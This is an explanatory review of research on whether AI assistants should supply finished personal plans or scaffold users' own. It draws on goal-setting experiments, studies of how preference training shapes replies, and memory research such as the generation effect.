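# When an AI assistant should help users build their own plans instead of supplying finished ones

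## What does it mean to supply a plan or to help build one?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can write a plan for almost any personal goal, including getting fit, changing careers or repairing a friendship. They can also help people write their own plans by asking questions, suggesting a structure or commenting on a draft. Which kind of help serves people better is partly a question for psychologists, who have long studied how making a plan affects its execution. It is also a question about how companies train and test assistants, because such a plan has no effect until the person carries it out, but companies mostly learn how much people liked the reply containing it.

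Suppose someone who exercised regularly until a year ago tells an assistant that they want to exercise three times a week again.

One possible reply is a complete eight-week schedule with sessions on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, including warm-ups and rest days. The schedule starts with twenty minutes of brisk walking, moves to running intervals in the third week and ends with half an hour of continuous running. The user can start on Monday without making any decisions.

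The assistant could instead ask which days usually have a free half hour and what exercise the user enjoyed before. The user answers that Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturday mornings are free, and that they would rather swim, since running used to hurt their knee. The assistant then asks what they will do when work runs late or the pool is shut. After some thought, the user settles on a twenty-minute walk from the front door. The resulting plan is three lines long, and the user made every decision in it. It has less information about training than the schedule does, and nothing on how quickly to build up after a year off.

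### From finished plans to questions

A *finished plan* is a complete goal or course of action that the assistant writes and the user only has to accept and carry out. *Scaffolding* is the questions, structure, examples or feedback an assistant gives to help users write their own. Several forms of help combine the two.

| Form of help | What the assistant contributes | What the user contributes |
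|---|---|---|
| Finished plan | Days, activity, duration and progression for eight weeks | Acceptance |
| Draft to edit | The same schedule, with an invitation to change it | Corrections, such as swimming in place of running |
| Menu of options | Several ways to fit in three sessions a week | A choice among them, and the details |
| Feedback on the user's draft | Comments, for instance that three hard sessions are a lot for the first week | The first draft and the revision |
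| Questions only | Questions about days, activity and fallback | Every part of the plan |

Whether an assistant has supplied a plan or helped build one depends as much on what the user does with the reply as on the reply's form. A draft is in effect a finished plan if the user accepts it unchanged, and a user can also treat a finished plan as a draft by rewriting it.

Psychologists who study goal-setting divide goals into those people set for themselves, those they set jointly with someone else, and those another person assigns to them. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimized but Unowned* that a goal from an AI model fits none of the three. No boss or doctor has imposed it and nobody has negotiated it, yet the model presents it as a complete statement of what the user personally wants.

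In practice people seem to move back and forth along the range. In *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) watched 14 people use ChatGPT to plan something of their own choosing, such as weight loss, managing anxiety, a trip to Japan or dealing with problems with a girlfriend, and then interviewed them. Of the 89 prompts, only 11 served mainly to start a plan. Another 24 asked for more detail, 15 looked for information or checked it, 13 supplied background and 9 asked for a revision. One participant built a weekly fitness plan over twelve prompts, supplied their age, schedule and fitness level along the way, and at one point demanded to know where the calorie and protein figures came from. The counts partly reflect the set-up, because the researchers offered templates that first requested a plan and then refined it. However, the participant with the fitness plan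 wrote all twelve prompts unaided.

Most participants with personal or health goals treated ChatGPT's plans as provisional outlines. They liked having a large goal broken into small steps, but complained that the plans were generic or idealised and took little account of their free time. One said that "too detailed plans make me anxious". Another participant, preparing for the Japan trip, told ChatGPT that its plan was too general and that it should ask more questions, in effect requesting scaffolding after receiving a finished plan. Wang and Liu concluded that ChatGPT was good at easing doubts about how to structure a plan and less good with doubts about carrying it out, though they did not observe anyone carrying out a plan. The participants were few, already willing to experiment with AI, and planning in a session of about two hours with a researcher present.

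### Goals, plans and the intention–behaviour gap

A goal is an outcome someone wants, and a plan lays out the actions that should lead to it. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) describe intentions as instructions that people give themselves, and they make a similar distinction between two kinds. A goal intention concerns an outcome ("I intend to get fit again"), while a behavioural intention concerns a particular action ("I intend to swim on Tuesday").

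Exercise researchers further divide plans into two kinds. *Action planning* settles what exercise a person will do, and when, where and how often. *Coping planning* prepares for obstacles, such as by planning to walk from the front door if the pool is shut. *From Intention to Enactment* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,670 Chinese undergraduates, who were questioned three times over about a month. Among those who intended to exercise regularly, students with more detailed action plans were more likely to report regular exercise at the end. Coping plans did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for action plans, habit and strength of intention, although an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) had suggested that coping plans matter more. These findings are correlations, so they cannot establish that the plans caused the exercise.

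*Follow-through* means whether, and how far, a person does what the plan says. People often fail to follow through. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the cross‐section* that the gap between intention and behaviour is usually measured as the share of people intending to act who do not. For physical activity, the meta-analysis *The intention-behaviour gap in physical activity* (2023) puts this share at 47.6%, from 25 samples with 29,600 participants.

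The student survey defined exercise much as the example does, as at least three sessions a week of at least twenty minutes each. Of the students, 43.23% intended to exercise this much and reported doing so, while 23.77% intended to but reported that they were not. Dividing 23.77 by the sum of the two gives a gap of 35.48%. The gap may be lower here partly because the students classified themselves by choosing one statement from a list.

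Both percentages describe groups, and Jekauc and colleagues warn against applying them to individuals. Someone who plans three swims in a week and does two counts as a failure under a yes-or-no criterion. Intentions also change. In one study they cite, about half of the variation in people's intentions to be active came from changes within the same person over time. The returning exerciser may sincerely intend to exercise on Sunday evening but have little interest by Thursday.

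Even a strong intention can fail for mundane reasons. Sheeran and Webb list forgetting, missing a good moment to act, failing to prepare (such as not bringing a swimming bag to the office), losing track of progress, and giving way to competing goals.

### Reading an effect size

Much of the evidence on planning comes from experiments that compare the averages of two groups. The effect size *d* expresses the difference in standard deviations, the standard deviation being a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

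d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people who plan one way exercise 2.0 times a week on average, people who plan another way exercise 1.5 times, and the standard deviation is one session. Then d is 0.5. If the results follow a bell curve, about 69% of the second group exercise less than the average member of the first group. If d were 0, the figure would be 50%.

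As a rough guide, Sheeran and Webb call an effect size of 0.36 small-to-medium, 0.65 medium-to-large and 1.98 large. The 0.65 is the average benefit of if-then plans, which tie an action to a specific situation. The other two come from comparisons that matter for judging planning help, because they show that a large effect on something that ought to lead to action can produce a much smaller effect on the action itself. When experimenters produced a medium-to-large change in what people intended, behaviour changed by only 0.36. When they prompted people to monitor their progress, monitoring rose by 1.98, but the behaviour it was supposed to improve changed by 0.40.

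### A good goal on paper

The most familiar standard for a well-made goal is the SMART checklist, which today usually stands for specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. By this standard, "Get back in shape" is a poor goal and "Swim for thirty minutes on Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday until the end of March, and tick off each session" is a good one. The checklist began in management. In George Doran's 1981 version, the A stood for "assignable", meaning that a manager could say who would do the job, and the R for "realistic".

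Language models are good at writing goals that meet SMART criteria. In an experiment described in the next section, AI-written goals scored higher on these criteria than participants' own (d = 2.26). Chi and colleagues, who ran the experiment, call SMART a checklist for the form of a goal, not a full account of why goals work. Goal-setting research finds that a goal's effect also depends on the person's commitment, ability and belief that they can do what it requires, and on feedback along the way. A grader can score the swimming goal above without knowing whether the person wants to swim.

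The same difficulty arises in judging assistants more broadly. Most research on AI writing help concerns texts that are complete on delivery, such as emails and summaries, which a reader can judge by reading them. Chi and colleagues point out that a personal goal or plan gets its value from what the person does afterwards. The eight-week schedule could be safe, accurate and well laid out and still be of little use to someone who drops it after four days.

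The line between delivered texts and texts to act on is not always clear. A travel itinerary is a plan, but much of the work is done once the traveller has made the bookings. Accordingly, Wang and Liu's participants wanted precise, executable detail for trips and parties, while those working on health or relationships often found detail restrictive. A plan is harder to judge from its text alone the more it depends on repeated effort over weeks.

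### How assistants learn which replies people like

Companies adjust their models with *preference-based training*, often under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard steps. A language model writes two or more replies to a prompt, and people mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The scores have to reproduce the human choices according to the rule

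P(reply 1 preferred to reply 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Developers then train the language model further so that it writes replies with high scores.

A single comparison does not show what the rater was rewarding. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and recommends checking recent sources, and the rater prefers this reply. The rater may have preferred it because it was more up to date, longer, more careful, or any combination of these. Separating these qualities requires many comparisons in which they do not usually occur together.

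Ratings from ordinary users can also enter training. In an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in that update. A rating of the eight-week schedule records what the user thought of it on the day it arrived.

This way of collecting judgements plausibly favours finished plans. A rater comparing the schedule with the two questions about free days and favourite exercise can check the schedule at once, but the worth of the questions depends on a conversation that has not happened yet. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that a similar effect explains why models guess at the meaning of ambiguous requests instead of asking. Annotators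 rank only candidates for the next reply, so they may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question.

There is evidence for parts of this. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 replies from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale in late 2023. Among replies to the same prompt, length was the strongest correlate of a high rating, with one extra standard deviation of length associated with 5.56 more points. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, by 1.93 points. An eight-week schedule has both the length and the headings that went with higher ratings. According to research collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training can amplify such a preference even when the preference data favour longer replies only slightly.

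The evidence about questions is more direct. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of preference data, and found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. They also found that models trained on real human preferences produced fewer clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements than before that training, by an average of 7.0% or 12.1% depending on the training method. The test conversations were about emotional support, where human helpers ask many questions. None of these researchers compared supplying a finished plan with helping someone write one, so a preference for finished plans is still an inference from longer answers and fewer questions.

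## Do people act less on goals that an AI wrote for them?

Training may favour finished plans, but this would matter little if people carried them out as readily as their own. Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far, an experiment comparing goals that people wrote themselves with goals that an AI model wrote for them.

### Own goals against GPT-5.2's

In early 2026, the researchers recruited 470 US adults online, leaving out anyone who had already made a New Year's resolution. They preregistered the experiment, putting their hypotheses on record before collecting data.

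Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their general *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do what is required. Everyone then wrote at least 100 words about the past year, covering where their time and energy had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The instructions did not mention goals.

Participants were then randomly assigned to write their own goals or receive goals written by AI. The first group read a paragraph about the SMART criteria and wrote three goals of 30 to 50 words each. The software blocked pasting to keep out text from other AI tools. For the second group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used each participant's reflection to write three goals of the same length in the first person. These participants could not change the goals and had to retype them word for word, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

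Participants then rated their goals from 1 to 7 on several scales, including one for *psychological ownership*, the feeling that a goal is "mine". Two weeks later 332 people returned, 169 who had written their own goals and 163 who had received the AI's. They first wrote down what they remembered of their goals. The researchers then showed them the goals again and asked whether they had taken at least one concrete action towards each one.

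| Measure | Own goals | AI-written goals | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26, favouring the AI |
| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38, favouring own goals |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19, favouring own goals |
| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13, favouring own goals |
| Confidence in achieving the goal (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62, favouring own goals |
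| Goals acted on, out of three | 1.95 | 1.43 | about 0.55, favouring own goals |
| People who acted on two or more | 72.8% | 46.6% | |

Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the goals against the SMART criteria. Four human raters scored 90 of the goals and found a similar gap.

People were less confident of achieving the AI's goals, even though they rated those goals as less difficult. The researchers had expected confidence to be at least as high, because clearer goals usually seem more attainable. Perhaps it is hard for people to feel capable of something they do not much want to do. Ownership ratings also varied far more for the AI's goals, with a standard deviation of 1.90 against 0.86, so some participants evidently felt the goals were their own while others hardly did.

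After two weeks, people remembered their own goals more accurately than the AI's, both the general topic and details such as amounts and deadlines. The AI's goals contained more of these details, and participants had typed out every word of them. Ownership of the AI's goals was still low, at 4.23.

The effect on action is about 0.55 (calculated from the published test statistic), less than half the effect on ownership. This difference fits the pattern Sheeran and Webb describe, but the effect on action is still sizeable for a session of fifteen to twenty minutes.

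### How much of the effect ran through ownership?

Chi and colleagues argue that people acted less on the AI's goals partly because they felt less ownership of them. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through some intermediate variable (the mediator) and a part that does not. In simplified form, the analysis fits two equations:

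ownership = a × (wrote own goals) + other influences

action = c × (wrote own goals) + b × ownership + other influences

"Wrote own goals" is 1 for people who wrote their own goals and 0 for people who received the AI's. The product a × b is the indirect effect through ownership, and c is the remaining direct effect. Because acting is a yes-or-no outcome, the second equation predicts the log-odds of acting, which is the logarithm of the odds (the chance that someone acts divided by the chance that they don't).

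The indirect effect, through ownership, was 0.41 and the direct effect was 0.84, so measured ownership accounted for about a third of the estimated total effect on action (32% by the researchers' own figure). The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.02 to 0.81, so it could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

Ownership seemed to explain far more of the difference in attitudes, between 84% and 108%. (A share above 100% means that the remaining direct effect was in the opposite direction.) These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants answered all the questions in one sitting and some of the questions overlap. The ownership scale included "I feel like these are *my* goals" and the importance rating asked whether the goal "reflects what I truly want", so few people would agree with one and reject the other.

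The causal claim has a deeper problem, because the researchers randomised who wrote the goals but not ownership itself. Receiving AI-written goals therefore caused lower ownership (a), but b is only a correlation between owning a goal and acting on it, and anything that raises both will inflate it.

Suppose GPT-5.2 gives two people the goal of running five kilometres by April. One has already entered a race with a friend. She sees the goal as her own and goes running. The other has never wanted to run, feels no ownership of the goal and stays at home. The person who feels ownership is also the one who runs, but having already entered the race could explain both.

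Chi and colleagues call the causal direction "unambiguous" because they measured ownership before participants had a chance to act. This timing shows that acting on the goals during those two weeks cannot have caused the earlier feeling of ownership. It does not rule out the race entry as a cause of both, because the entry came first. A better test would vary how much ownership people feel over the same goal and measure how much they act on it. The comparison between the two groups does not depend on whether ownership leads to action, but the explanation for it does.

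### People with low self-efficacy

People with low general self-efficacy lost the most ownership. The loss was about 55% larger for someone one standard deviation below the average than for someone one standard deviation above it. People at both levels still lost a good deal, and allowing for this difference explained only another 1.5% of the variation in ownership scores. Commitment followed the same pattern more weakly, but confidence in achieving the particular goals did not follow it.

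Chi and colleagues see a paradox here because they think, based on earlier work on self-efficacy, that people who doubt themselves are the most likely to ask an AI for help. Their participants had not sought help, and the researchers report no test of whether the gap in action was wider for people with low self-efficacy. The result is a reason to be cautious about doing more of the work for hesitant users, but it does not establish that such users follow through less.

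### What else could explain the gap?

Because people were randomly assigned, the difference can't be because more motivated people chose to write their own goals. But random assignment doesn't show which feature of receiving AI-written goals caused the difference.

The most important alternative explanation is that GPT-5.2 often chose the wrong goals. It had to infer what people wanted from a description of their past year, and its instructions called for three goals on clearly different themes. Someone who wrote about long hours and a tiring commute might receive a goal about evening walks when they want another job. They would feel little ownership of the walks and have good reason not to take them, and it would make little difference who worded the goal. Chi and colleagues partly accept this explanation. They did not measure how well the goals suited people, and they suggest that a model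 that knew more about a user's history and values might narrow the gap.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about asking an AI what one's goals should be than about asking it how to reach a goal one already has. The returning exerciser in the earlier example has already decided to exercise three times a week and only needs the sessions planned. An assistant that writes the schedule makes many decisions for this user, but the goal is still the user's own.

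Participants also had not asked for AI-written goals, as people ordinarily would, and the researchers do not discuss this difference. Someone who requests a schedule has already decided that they want one, so they may welcome it. Earlier research on AI ghostwriting, which Chi and colleagues cite, found an ownership loss of about 0.21, compared with 1.38 here. The loss may be larger here because personal goals matter more to people than other texts, but it could also come from receiving goals they had not asked for and had no say in.

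The researchers acknowledge that participants could not edit the goals, and they call for studies of other arrangements. They argue that the retyping, if anything, worked against their hypothesis, presumably because people tend to value things more when they put effort into them. But copying out statements about their own wishes while software checked every word could equally have irritated participants.

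Some evidence from a related setting suggests that a chance to revise may not be enough. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to state a goal about walking, screen time or diet. Most received a small app that an AI model built for their goal, while a comparison group got a fixed app. People felt more ownership when the model had also taken their interests into account. Being able to revise the app in plain language had no detectable effect, and those who revised most were less satisfied, possibly because dissatisfied people keep revising. None of the AI-built versions did detectably better than the fixed app on the preregistered measures. All measurements were taken at the end of the session, so the study doesn't show whether anyone walked more. The results do suggest that fit matters for ownership, which supports the idea that poorly chosen goals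 explain part of the gap.

The study also relied on participants to report their own actions, as Chi and colleagues concede, and it counted one swim as much as six. They reply that ownership in the first session predicted action two weeks later, so participants were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This only partly answers the concern, because the same people reported both ownership and action. Someone who has said that three goals are truly their own may not want to admit having done nothing about them. Self-written goals were also less specific, which makes it easier to find something that counts as an action towards them. The researchers asked participants to describe what they had done, which may have discouraged them from making things up, but did not check the actions independently.

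People who wrote their own goals may also have chosen things they were already doing. Leaving out people with New Year's resolutions deals with only part of this problem. Someone who already swam every Tuesday without having made a resolution could write down swimming as a goal and truthfully report two weeks later that they swam, even though the goal had no effect. GPT-5.2 could pick up existing habits only if the reflection mentioned them. The researchers did not ask everyone at the start what they were already doing, which would have settled the question.

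Finally, every group had goals, so the experiment can't show whether AI-written goals did less good than self-written ones or more harm. People acted on nearly half of the goals the AI gave them, which may be more than they would have done with no goals at all. The people who wrote their own goals also had light scaffolding in the form of a guided reflection, an explanation of SMART criteria and a required length. More elaborate scaffolding doesn't always work better. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that improved people's goals without raising their commitment.

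The gap was large and appeared for each of the three goals, so people in this situation probably did act less on the goals the AI wrote. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the AI having written the goals, rather than from poor fit or existing habits. The paper dates from September 2026, and no replication seems to have appeared since.

### A trial in which most people followed AI advice

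A larger trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, seems at first to suggest the opposite. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK residents, broadly representative of the population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions to identify a specific problem, and discussed it for twenty minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models.

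The researchers divided people at random among nine groups. Eight of them covered every combination of three choices about GPT-4o's instructions:

- minimal safety instructions, or detailed ones that called for evidence-based advice and joint decisions with the user;
- general advice, or specific actions the user could take;
- no background on the user, or access to their demographic details and questionnaire answers.

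The ninth group was a control, in which people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had. Access to personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two choices made no reliable difference. More than 60% reported following advice even when an automated grader judged the stakes to be high.

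In the control group, where people had only chatted about a hobby, 59.5% also said they had followed the AI's advice. GPT-4o offered suggestions in these conversations too, and trying a new recipe or board game takes little resolve. But some people may also tend to answer yes to such a question. Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered what they did or given the answer that looked better.

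The trial also measured well-being before the conversation, straight afterwards and at the follow-up, using a single score that combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the two groups scored about the same, with a difference of −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so a substantial benefit over talking about hobbies is unlikely.

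Within the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who had not, including when the advice was about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, so following the advice may not have caused the improvement.

### Why the two results are compatible

Luettgau and colleagues compared advice on a personal problem with conversation about a hobby, and nobody in their trial wrote a plan alone. Chi and colleagues, by contrast, compared AI-written goals with self-written ones. So three-quarters of people may well follow some of an assistant's advice and still do less than they would have with their own plan.

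The two studies also measured action differently. The UK trial counted people as following the advice if they said yes to a single question about a whole conversation, which might have contained a dozen suggestions. In the goals experiment, 46.6% of people acted on at least two of three separate goals, so the share who acted on at least one must be higher.

A yes-or-no answer about whether someone took advice can hide how closely they followed it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an experiment that observed people's choices, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension pot among eleven investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. After seeing an AI's recommended portfolio, 81% revised their own. Nearly all of these moved towards the recommendation, but on average they went only about half way. Most would presumably say that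 they had taken the advice. Revising a portfolio also takes only a few minutes, whereas people have to keep following an exercise plan for several weeks, even on evenings when they are tired.

People in the UK trial also had more influence over the advice. They picked the problem, could question or reject suggestions, and could steer the conversation towards something that suited them. Participants in the goals experiment could do none of this after the initial reflection. This may be one reason so many people in the UK trial reported following the advice, although Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people who asked more questions and raised more objections followed it more. Instructing the AI to make decisions jointly with the user also made no reliable difference, but this was one of more than a dozen instructions in the detailed safety prompt, so it was a weak test of collaboration.

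The well-being result shows that people can do what an assistant suggests and be no better off, which makes it difficult to judge assistants by follow-through alone. Chi and colleagues did not measure well-being, so we don't know whether the people who wrote their own goals, and did more about them, were any happier or healthier as a result.

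## Do people remember a plan better if they produce it?

Chi and colleagues found that people remember AI-written goals less accurately than their own, which may partly explain why they act less on the AI-written ones. Psychologists call the memory advantage of self-produced material the *generation effect*. They have studied it mostly with lists of words, which are very different from an exercise plan.

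### Completing a word or reading it

Slamecka and Graf (1978), in *The Generation Effect*, asked whether people remember a word better when they come up with it themselves. Some earlier experiments had let people produce whatever they liked, which made the comparison unfair, because people may choose words they already find easy to remember. Slamecka and Graf made sure everyone ended up with the same words. In the generating condition, a card showed the word *rapid* and the letter *f*, and the participant, who knew that the rule was "synonym", said "rapid, fast". In the reading condition, the card showed both words, and the participant read them aloud. Other cards called for opposites, rhymes, associated words or members of the same category.

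In the first experiment, 24 students went through 100 cards with word pairs and then tried to pick out the second word of each pair from three options. Students who had generated the words recognised more of them than students who had read them, and were more confident about their correct answers. The same advantage appeared in four further experiments, with 12 to 24 students each, when each student generated some words and read others, when students didn't know they would be tested, and when they had to recall the words without options. In the last experiment, students recalled 68% of the words they had generated and 61% of those they had read.

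Generating a word seemed to improve memory mainly for that word. Students who completed *save–c* were better at recognising *cave* afterwards, but no better at recognising *save*. When they had to recall the words instead, the results did not clearly show whether the benefit differed between the two.

Two meta-analyses confirm that people remember material better when they generate it than when they read it. *The generation effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) combined 445 effect sizes from 86 studies and found an average of 0.40. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) used 1,653 estimates from 310 experiments, each the average share of the material that people remembered in one condition. People remembered about 58% of what they generated and 48% of what they read. Smaller studies tended to report larger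 effects, possibly because small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Adjusting for this reduces the gap to about 8 percentage points. The two reviews draw on much of the same literature, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Both reviews also examined when the effect is larger or smaller. The detailed figures below for the 2007 review come from *Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023).

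| Condition | 2007 review (d) | 2020 review (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.40 | 10.2 |
| Same people generate some items and read others | 0.50 | 14.4 |
| Different people generate and read | 0.28 | 7.3 |
| Immediate test | 0.41 | 10.0 |
| Test after more than a day | 0.64 | 16.4 |
| 25 items or fewer | 0.60 | 12.2 |
| More than 50 items | 0.09 | 5.6 |

Studies in which some people read words and others generate them are the closest to planning with an assistant, because a user either reads a whole finished plan or writes a whole plan. In these studies, the memory benefit of generating words is about half as large as when the same people do both. The results after a delay are more encouraging for self-written plans, which people have to remember for weeks. After more than a day, memory for generated words held steady while memory for read words declined slightly, but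 only about 40 of the 2020 review's comparisons used such a long delay.

### Why generating helps

Effort alone probably doesn't explain why people remember what they generate better than what they read. In studies that included both easy and difficult generation tasks, McCurdy and colleagues found nearly the same advantage over reading for each, at 17.7 and 17.1 points. *Generation and the subjective feeling of "aha!" are independently related to learning* reports that Bertsch and colleagues had also found no link with difficulty. Making a user work harder is therefore unlikely to help by itself, which fits the poorer recall of the AI-written goals that people had retyped.

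Another theory is that when people are given a list with some words to generate and others to read, they pay more attention to the words they generate and neglect the rest. This would explain why the effect is smaller when one group generates the words and another group reads them. But the theory predicts that the effect should disappear in that case, and it only shrinks.

McCurdy and colleagues found the strongest support for a theory that combines two processes. To produce *fast* from *rapid*, a person has to think about the features of the word *fast* and about its connection with *rapid*. Thinking about the features helps the person tell the word apart from others in a recognition test, and thinking about the connection helps them recall it when prompted with *rapid*. The theory predicts an advantage on both kinds of test, and the reviewers found an advantage of 14.4 points for recognition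 and 13.2 for prompted recall. The advantage for recall without a prompt was 9.5 points. The support is indirect because the reviewers inferred the processes from test scores, and they call for studies that measure the processes separately.

Generating improved memory for words and for numbers, such as the answers to sums, but made almost no difference with meaningless strings of letters (0.4 points). People who generated a word were 8.0 points better at remembering circumstances such as where they had learned it, but 5.3 points worse at remembering its colour or typeface. McCurdy and colleagues think this is because generating a word directs attention to its meaning, while reading it directs attention to its appearance.

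### Blanks and open questions

McCurdy and colleagues sorted generation tasks into three levels of *constraint*, based on how much freedom they leave the participant. With low constraint, the participant sees *open* and responds with any word. With medium constraint, the participant also gets a rule, such as "give the opposite". With high constraint, the participant also sees the first letters, *cl*, so only *closed* fits.

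People remembered 64% of what they produced under low constraint, 59% under medium and 53% under high. The difference was largest when they had to recall the words without a prompt, where they remembered 48%, 35% and 30% respectively. There was no reliable difference in recognition tests.

These percentages compare generated words with one another across many studies, so they don't show how much each task improved memory compared with reading. The studies with freer tasks may also have differed in other ways. Two people independently rated how constrained the tasks were, and they agreed only moderately. Freer tasks also let people choose words they find memorable, a problem Slamecka and Graf had designed their experiments to avoid. McCurdy and colleagues reply that newer experiments that control for this still find an advantage for freer tasks.

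An assistant could offer the returning exerciser a template, "I will swim on ___ at ___", or ask, "How could you fit exercise into your week?" If the constraint finding carries over, people should find it easier to recall their answer to the open question unprompted. This extrapolates from word lists to plans, and the analogy is loose because even the template allows more freedom than many laboratory tasks. A user can fill in any of seven days, while a participant who sees *open–cl* has only one correct answer. An open question may also produce an answer that doesn't name a day, leaving the user with nothing precise to remember.

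In one respect, the laboratory results may understate the benefit for plans. Letting people choose something memorable spoils an experiment, but it helps someone making a plan. A user who picks Tuesday because a friend swims that day has an extra reason to remember it, and an assistant would know about the friend only if the user mentioned it.

### Mistakes and longer texts

McCurdy and colleagues cite an experiment in which one group generated words and another read them. The readers recalled more words immediately afterwards, but two days later the group that generated them had forgotten less and recalled slightly more.

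People also generate wrong answers. Slamecka and Graf left these out of their scoring, but someone planning alone has nobody to filter out their mistakes. Several studies cited in the 2020 review's discussion found that guessing wrongly can still help people learn the right answer if someone then corrects them. Without a correction, a user who decides to resume with three hard sessions in the first week would presumably remember that decision just as well as they would a sensible one, which is a reason for an assistant to comment on a user's draft.

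A plan is also longer than a word. Schindler and Richter pooled 129 effects from 20 studies of connected texts, in which people filled in missing letters or words, or put scrambled text back in order. The average benefit over reading the intact text was 0.41 (Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples). There are signs of the same bias towards large effects in small studies, and one correction reduces the estimate to 0.28. For texts of more than 900 words the benefit was only 0.05, but that figure comes from only twelve effects, and length did not reliably predict the benefit once the analysis allowed for other differences between studies.

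The type of task also mattered. With factual texts, reordering sentences helped much more (0.77) than filling in letters (0.23). Schindler and Richter's explanation is that a factual text already draws attention to individual facts, so readers gain more from a task that makes them connect the facts. In all these studies, however, people reconstructed a text that someone else had written rather than deciding what it should say, as people do when they write a plan.

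### Remembering at the right moment

All these experiments tested memory for past material. Carrying out a plan also requires *prospective memory*. *Redefining the pattern of age-prospective memory-paradox* (Schnitzspahn, Kvavilashvili and Altgassen, 2018) describes this as remembering to do something at a particular moment in the future, usually while busy with something else. The moment may be marked by an event, such as passing a post box when you have a letter to post, or by a time, such as two o'clock for a phone call. The returning exerciser could recite the whole plan on Sunday and still forget to stop at the pool on Tuesday.

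There is little direct evidence on whether people are better at remembering to act on an intention when it is their own. In *Volition in Prospective Memory* (2021), Vinding, Lindeløv and colleagues had 30 people watch coloured shapes appear in a two-by-two grid and report whether each was in the top or bottom half. When one particular shape appeared, they had to report whether it was on the left or right instead. In some rounds participants chose this target from five shapes, and in others the computer chose it. They responded correctly to 92.8% of the targets they had chosen and 91.5% of those the computer had chosen, and their average reaction times differed by three milliseconds. A statistical model of speed and accuracy also favoured no difference.

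This counts against the idea that choosing alone improves prospective memory, but it is weak evidence about plans. The choice of shape had no consequences. The target appeared in a fifth of the trials, so people had to keep it in mind throughout. Scores were above 90%, which left little room for improvement. Vinding and colleagues think a more complex task could well produce a difference.

Schnitzspahn and colleagues compared how well 53 younger and older adults carried out everyday intentions. Participants listed things they already meant to do over the next few days and also received tasks from the researchers, such as sending a text message at an agreed time. Younger adults reported carrying out 82% of their own intentions and older adults 85%. Success on the researchers' tasks ranged from 56% to 93%, depending on the task and the age group. This isn't a fair test of whether people remember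 a plan better if they produce it. People usually gave themselves a loose target such as Monday evening, while the agreed calls and messages had to arrive within ten minutes of a set time. Participants also judged for themselves whether they had carried out their own intentions, whereas the researchers could check whether a message had arrived.

The participants used reminders for about 12% to 13% of their own intentions, compared with 36% to 68% of the researchers' tasks. They may have trusted themselves to remember what mattered to them, or felt less need for a reminder when the timing was loose. Either way, people can make up for a weaker memory of a supplied task by setting an alarm.

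### What a written copy or a phone reminder changes

The generation effect concerns how well people recall what a plan says, and a user with a written copy doesn't need to recall that. The eight-week schedule stays complete in the chat history even if the user forgets what it says, but it only helps if the user remembers to open it. A phone reminder can also prompt the user to open it at the right time.

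Pepper and colleagues (2022) found in laboratory experiments that reminders made people less likely to forget to do things they had planned, especially when they had a lot to keep in mind. In the fourth experiment, reminders helped only when they named both the signal to act on and the action to take. "When you leave work on Tuesday, go to the pool" should therefore be more useful than "Remember to exercise", whoever wrote the plan.

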